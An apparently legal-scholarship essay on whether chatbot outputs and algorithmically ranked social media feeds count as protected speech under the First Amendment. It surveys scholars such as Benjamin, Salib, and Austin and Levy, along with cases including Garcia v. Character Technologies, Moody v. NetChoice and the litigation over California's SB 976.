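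Grimmelmann thus gives a better reason than Benjamin does for Benjamin's tentative limit on hidden editing, which is that users can't choose sensibly among search engines if one of them deceives them. Grimmelmann's rule would still be hard to enforce against a careful company, which could define "helpful" to include whatever its own pages offer. It would also do little about a dominant company that openly admits favoring its own pages. For that problem, Grimmelmann suggests that the law could sometimes make a company separate hosting from selection, or open its platform to competing services that select content for users.

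### The Belgian Marxist

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston and an adviser to the Center for AI Safety, thinks that scholars have greatly overestimated what listeners' rights can do. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), he wants governments to be able to stop AI systems from doing things such as helping someone make a pandemic virus, and fears that heightened scrutiny would defeat or weaken the necessary laws. He introduces the article as an answer to Massaro and Norton, Cass Sunstein, and Volokh and others, but doesn't name Benjamin among his opponents.

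Salib argues that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a chatbot answers a question. Its makers and users have usually never thought of what it produces. Austin and Levy (2025) share this doubt about authorship in *Speech Certainty*. The AI may be the real author, but it has no constitutional rights. The example of corporations doesn't help, because on Salib's reading they only assert the rights of the people in them. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign affiliates of an American organisation had no First Amendment rights, since foreigners abroad have none to pass on. On this view, a company can't claim its chatbot's words if no person can.

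Salib accepts that Americans have a First Amendment interest in hearing speakers who lack rights of their own, but he says that this interest is weak on its own. He relies mainly on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American academics had invited a Belgian Marxist to speak at Stanford and the government refused him a visa under a law barring advocates of world communism. A similar restriction on speakers with rights would have faced at least strict scrutiny, but the Court upheld the refusal because the government had a "legitimate and bona fide" reason.

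Sunstein had dismissed *Mandel* as a case about immigration. Salib replies with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another immigration case, about a foreign union organiser who had published communist literature. The organiser had speech rights because he lived in the United States, and the Court would not allow his deportation without proof that he advocated violent overthrow of the government. *Pell v. Procunier* (1974) did not involve immigration. Journalists wanted to interview particular prisoners face to face. Prisoners had no right to such interviews, and the Court accepted California's "substantial" reason for refusing them, which was that media attention gave a few inmates too much influence over the rest.

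Salib concludes that the government should be able to regulate AI outputs whenever it has a genuine and legitimate reason. He would leave chatbots some First Amendment protection, but he wants courts to review regulations much less strictly than listener theories suggest. Under his test, a state could probably ban the Tolstoy Bot's novels to protect human authors, but it probably could not ban only the novels that mock its governor, since Salib notes that even the weakest right to receive information does not allow "narrowly partisan or political" restrictions.

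The precedents support Salib less firmly than this suggests. Courts defer to the government about borders and to prison officials about prisons, so *Mandel* and *Pell* each have another explanation. The Supreme Court formally decided *Bridges* by interpreting a statute, as Salib acknowledges in a footnote. And in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the Post Office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the recipients, not on any rights of the foreign senders. Salib could answer that the law burdened Americans directly by making them reveal to officials what they wanted to read, but a law that made people register before asking a chatbot about communism would do the same.

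### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A federal court in Florida faced this question in 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, whose customers talk with chatbot characters, after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of the service, died by suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbots' output.

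Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a bookseller can assert those of its customers. But she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, and refused to dismiss the case on that ground. She treated the users' right as a right to receive speech, which the company could invoke only after showing that the output was speech. Kaminski, by contrast, treats the effect of the Tolstoy Bot's novels on readers as itself a reason to count the novels as speech.

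Conway did not rule out that chatbot output is speech, and the company could have raised the argument again with more evidence. But the parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed her ruling.

Advocates of coverage still make the case that she found incomplete. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, argues that the right to receive information lets Americans encounter ideas "regardless of source" and judge them for themselves. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* relies partly on a federal appeals court's decision that computer code is speech because it often conveys information that people can understand and assess. A chatbot's answers easily meet that description. But people wrote the code in that case, so the court did not need to consider whether an audience's understanding is enough by itself.

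### Benjamin's reply

Benjamin considered listeners' interests in 2026 but still thought coverage required a human speaker. In his view, covering speech with no meaningful human involvement would transform First Amendment law enough to call for caution. In 2013, he similarly resisted excluding algorithms because doing so would disturb too much existing law. Here the people who want coverage are asking for the large change, so the same respect for precedent counts against them. Massaro, Norton and Kaminski would dispute that the change is so large, since they think First Amendment law already focuses mainly on listeners. *Garcia* suggests that at least one judge is not ready to accept that view.

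Waiting would do the most harm in politics. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* describes a hypothetical man who tells an AI system to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI" and leaves it to choose the targets, the words and the publications. An alarmed state then bans autonomous electioneering. The man's instruction is surely speech, but it is unclear whether the AI's messages are, because Benjamin requires that humans make the decisions underlying the output. If a court held that the First Amendment did not cover the messages, the state would need only a rational reason to keep them from voters, including voters who wanted to read them.

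## Who is speaking when a learning system chooses the output?

Benjamin's argument holds so long as people make the decisions that underlie an output. That was easy to check when engineers wrote ranking rules by hand. Suppose an engineer at the search company in the test case writes a rule that moves a restaurant review up if it is recent and has photographs. If a restaurant owner asks why one review came first, the engineer can point to the rule and to the person who judged it a good one.

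An engineer who trains a system does not write that rule. The engineer collects past searches, each labelled with the result the user clicked, and sets a goal, such as predicting the click. The untrained system is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and its first predictions are little better than guesses. A training program measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. The finished formula may favour photographs because people click on them, and it may also favour something no engineer considered.

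Social media feeds mix the two approaches. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Davila, a federal judge in California, writes that Meta's models estimate the probability that a user will like a post, comment on it or watch a video to the end. The system then combines the estimates into a single score. People still decide what counts towards such a score. TikTok gives a video one point for a like, three for a share and five for a rewatch, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Determining Free Speech Rules for AI Algorithms*.

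Suppose a feed assigns one point to a like, three to a share and five to a rewatch, then scores each video by multiplying the points by the predicted chance of each action and adding the results. A cooking video with a 40 per cent chance of a like, a 10 per cent chance of a share and a 10 per cent chance of a rewatch scores 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.5, or 1.2. A news clip with chances of 60, 5 and 2 per cent scores 0.85, so the cooking video goes first. Somebody chose the points, but nobody chose the cooking video or wrote the rule that produced the 40 per cent prediction.

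### What the Court said in *Moody*

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned a Texas law that barred platforms from moderating posts by viewpoint and a Florida law that made them carry certain speakers, such as journalists and political candidates. According to The Regulatory Review, one federal appeals court upheld the Texas law because it saw moderation as censorship, while another ruled against the Florida law because it saw moderation as editing.

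NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, had challenged each law as a whole, which required it to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones. The lower courts had not made that comparison, so the Supreme Court sent both cases back without deciding whether either law was valid.

In her majority opinion, Justice Elena Kagan nevertheless reasoned that Facebook and YouTube make expressive choices like those of a newspaper or a parade organiser when they remove, label or demote posts under their own written standards. The Texas law interfered with these choices much as Florida's reply statute had interfered with the *Herald*'s in *Tornillo*. But in a footnote she set aside feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", with no independent standards for content.

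Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that opinion and wrote separately about algorithms. She accepted that people who decide to remove posts promoting a particular candidate are still editing if an algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure about a platform that automatically shows each user whatever the algorithm predicts that user will like. *Is an algorithmic feed 'speech'?* (Baughman, 2026) quotes another of her hypotheticals, in which the owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and simply ask it to remove "hateful" posts. That instruction leaves open what counts as hateful. Justice Samuel Alito, who did not join the majority opinion, also doubted that all moderation by AI deserves protection.

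In May 2026 Benjamin wrote that the Court had "squarely" stated his view of algorithmic editing. He is right about platforms that apply written content standards, and Barrett's first example is almost exactly his argument from 2013. The majority also told lower courts that its explanation "should inform" their further work on Facebook's and YouTube's main feeds.

"Squarely" is too strong for algorithmic editing in general. Langvardt and Rozenshtein argue that only the order sending the cases back binds lower courts, and that the rest is dicta, or remarks the Court did not need to reach its result. Austin and Levy note that Kagan limited the conclusion to "the current record" and called that record incomplete even for the largest platforms' main feeds. Reid (2026), in *Moody v. Netchoice and Telecom Law's First Amendment*, calls the ruling "enigmatic". Kagan's footnote also leaves out the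 feeds for which Benjamin's condition about human decisions is most in doubt. Only five justices, including Barrett, joined the passages about the platforms' speech. A lower court could therefore hold that a feed based on predicted clicks is not speech without defying the Supreme Court.

### Knowing what one has said

Austin and Levy, two lawyers in California, would exclude far more than Kagan's footnote does. Under their principle of "speech certainty", something is speech only if "the speaker knows what he said when he said it". The speaker may have chosen the words badly or been misunderstood, but can still identify the words. Austin and Levy find this principle in founding-era definitions of speech, the purposes of the First Amendment, and the precedents on editors and on expressive conduct such as the flag display in *Spence*.

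Code that engineers write by hand passes Austin and Levy's test, even when it includes an element of chance, because the programmer has dictated the rules. A trained system fails because its predictions are probabilities, some of them will be wrong, and its makers can't know in advance which ones. Austin and Levy conclude that its output is not the programmer's speech, so the First Amendment does not cover it. Their introduction criticizes the platforms' arguments in *Moody*, not Benjamin's, but he shares the premise they attack, that people still speak when a computer applies their judgment. Under their test, his argument would still cover hand-written algorithms but not trained ones.

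A feed's owner might have one written rule, no threats of violence, and enforce it with a filter trained on labelled examples. If users post a million threats and the filter catches 95 per cent, 50,000 stay up, and the company doesn't know which. For Austin and Levy, that uncertainty means the feed is not the company's speech. This is hard to accept, because the company has stated what it refuses to carry and the 950,000 removals enforce that decision. A law ordering it to leave threats up would override the decision just as much as if employees had removed the posts. In *Hurley*, the Supreme Court treated a parade as its organisers' speech, although they did not write the banners and probably could not have recited them all.

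Austin and Levy could answer that a human moderator who leaves a threat up has at least looked at it. But where a platform relies on trained filters, their test would still remove coverage from the kind of moderation that the *Moody* majority treated as expression. They think a fuller record should lead courts to that result.

A second feed has no rule about content and shows each user the posts that user is most likely to click. Nobody at the company has formed a view about what should appear, and an employee would have to look up what a particular user saw last night. The argument from speech certainty is much stronger here. But the same result follows from the narrower point that the company has no judgment about content for the algorithm to apply. Benjamin could accept that point and keep his test, since he requires a substantive message from a human. Or he could insist that "you will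 probably want to see this" is a sufficient message, but then he would need to answer Kagan's footnote.

### Choices in the design

The law professor Francesca Procaccini and the computer scientist Wendy Tam think humans are still the speakers when a learning system chooses the output. In "Algorithmic Speech", as Vanderbilt Law School describes the article, they argue that people build their values and intentions into these systems at every stage, so the algorithms are agents of human expression. Their examples include TikTok's points, Elon Musk's announcements of planned "algorithm tweaks", and Meta executives' announcements that Facebook would change its approach to content. They extend the argument to language models, and say that even the randomness in a model's output is a deliberate choice by its designers and does not show that the computer is acting by itself.

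As Vanderbilt describes it, the article defends a premise that Benjamin shares but does not address his argument. It helps him most where executives change a feed because of what it contains. If Facebook's managers decide that users should see less political news and retrain the system accordingly, they have made an editorial decision, even though they did not pick any individual posts. The point about randomness helps him less, because a person who decides to roll a die does not choose the number. Many design choices also have nothing to do with any message. For example, a system may give a rewatch five points only because rewatching sells advertisements.

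Procaccini and Tam do not think coverage should stop most regulation. They would uphold a law that serves an important interest in health, safety or personal autonomy, does not aim to suppress a viewpoint, and restricts no more than current technology makes necessary. Laws requiring platforms to leave engagement-based feeds off until a user turns them on would meet this test. Benjamin's coverage argument is compatible with this, because he claims only that the government must justify such laws.

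### California's personalised feeds

A 2024 California statute, SB 976, forbids platforms to give minors "addictive feeds" unless a parent consents. The term covers feeds that use information about the minor or the minor's device to select or rank other users' posts. The statute exempts posts that the minor has expressly requested and results for search terms that the platform does not tie to the minor.

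NetChoice challenged the statute as a whole, and Davila refused to block its rules on feeds. Writing for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Nelson (2025) upheld that refusal in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* reports that Nelson had said at the hearing that addictive algorithms "might be actually worse than a carcinogen". The court placed feeds on a range, from those that express a platform's own message to those that reflect users' revealed preferences, and held that each company would have to show where its feed fell on that range. Meta, Google and TikTok therefore brought their own suits in November 2025.

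In August 2026 Davila ruled against all three companies at this early stage. Each had described its message as roughly "we think you will find this interesting". Davila answered that the algorithm, not the company, supplies the content of such a message. A user who watches cat videos gets more of them, regardless of what the company's directors think of cats, so on this view the feed is "merely a mirror". When a company bans nudity, by contrast, people supply the content themselves, and their rule carries a moral judgment.

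The companies had also argued, as Procaccini and Tam do, that employees design the system, set its goals and monitor it. Davila replied that human involvement cannot turn something that expresses nothing into expression. He also did not accept that moderation and personalisation are inseparable. The companies first remove posts that break their standards and then rank what is left, and SB 976 restricts only the second step.

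Meta fairly read Kagan's footnote as excluding only feeds that respond *solely* to users' behaviour, and noted that Facebook also applies content standards. But a feed outside that exclusion is not automatically speech, and Davila held that some moderation does not make the whole feed expressive.

Davila does not cite Benjamin, but the ruling conflicts with a broad reading of his test. "You will find this interesting" resembles "this page is relevant", which even Whitney and Simpson accept as a message of Google's rankings. Davila's search for a moral judgment is also odd, since a newspaper editor who prints a kitten photograph because readers like kittens is surely editing. The better distinction is that the editor has seen the photograph, whereas Davila found the platforms' predictions "divorced from any understanding of the underlying content". If higher courts adopt that distinction,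 search rankings learned from clicks could lose coverage too.

The company in the restaurant test case would still have an argument against the statute. Davila stressed that SB 976 does not make a platform carry any particular message or stop it from excluding posts it dislikes, whereas the restaurant statute dictates which page comes first. Even a company that had never formed an opinion about the two review pages might reasonably object to Congress imposing one.

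The companies also relied on their users' right to receive information. Davila answered that minors can still search for whatever they want. But YouTube hosts 20 billion videos, and a teenager can't search for a singer they have never heard of. The videos are also other people's speech, whether or not the feed is YouTube's, so this claim avoids the problem that troubled the judge in *Garcia*. Mackey (2026) reports in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* that the digital rights group EFF and two other organisations have centred their appeal brief on the teenagers' own rights. The Ninth Circuit could accept that argument and apply heightened scrutiny without deciding whether a feed is anyone's speech.

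California may enforce the rules for now. Davila refused to suspend them during the appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that the state filed its brief in the Ninth Circuit on 6 October. The August order is preliminary, and Davila acknowledged that further evidence could change the result. In September state lawmakers passed a stricter bill, which MediaPost's *California Lawmakers Pass Ban On 'Addictive' Features* (2026) describes as an outright ban on algorithmic recommendations for users under 16.

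### Giving up the editor

Langvardt and Rozenshtein want courts to weigh the burden a law puts on expression against the government's reasons for it, rather than search for an editor. According to The Regulatory Review, they think that removing a post, banning a user and promoting a video are too different to share one label. A court would consider the interests of the platform, the people who post and the public. A small site devoted to one viewpoint would have a stronger claim than a huge one that presents itself as a public square.

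This approach suits the feed based on predicted clicks. A judge could give the platform's interest little weight, take the teenagers' interest seriously and examine California's evidence of harm, all without identifying a speaker. But companies and legislatures would find it harder to predict the result, and much would depend on how a judge valued each interest. Langvardt and Rozenshtein dispute the framework Benjamin takes from the precedents more than his reading of any one precedent.

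Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, reads the precedents much as Benjamin does but regrets their consequences. Mei argues that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has moved from protecting the free circulation of information to protecting editors' control over their own message. Mei concludes that courts will probably strike down laws that prescribe how platforms moderate, and that AI-generated content is protected speech despite its harms. The second conclusion goes further than Benjamin's argument, which still requires a human speaker. Mei objects to the doctrine that Benjamin takes as given, arguing that it is becoming "a generalized veto on governance itself".

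Davila's order is some evidence that the veto is less general than that. Mei expects trouble for a New York law on children's feeds, and compares it to a California order, struck down by the Supreme Court in 1986, that made a utility include another group's material with its bills. Davila considered the same precedent and found that SB 976 did not interfere in a similar way. If the Ninth Circuit reverses Davila's order, Mei's forecast will look better. Benjamin shares some of Mei's unease but wants courts to keep the doctrine, while Mei wants them to rebuild it to deal with automated speech and concentrated private power.
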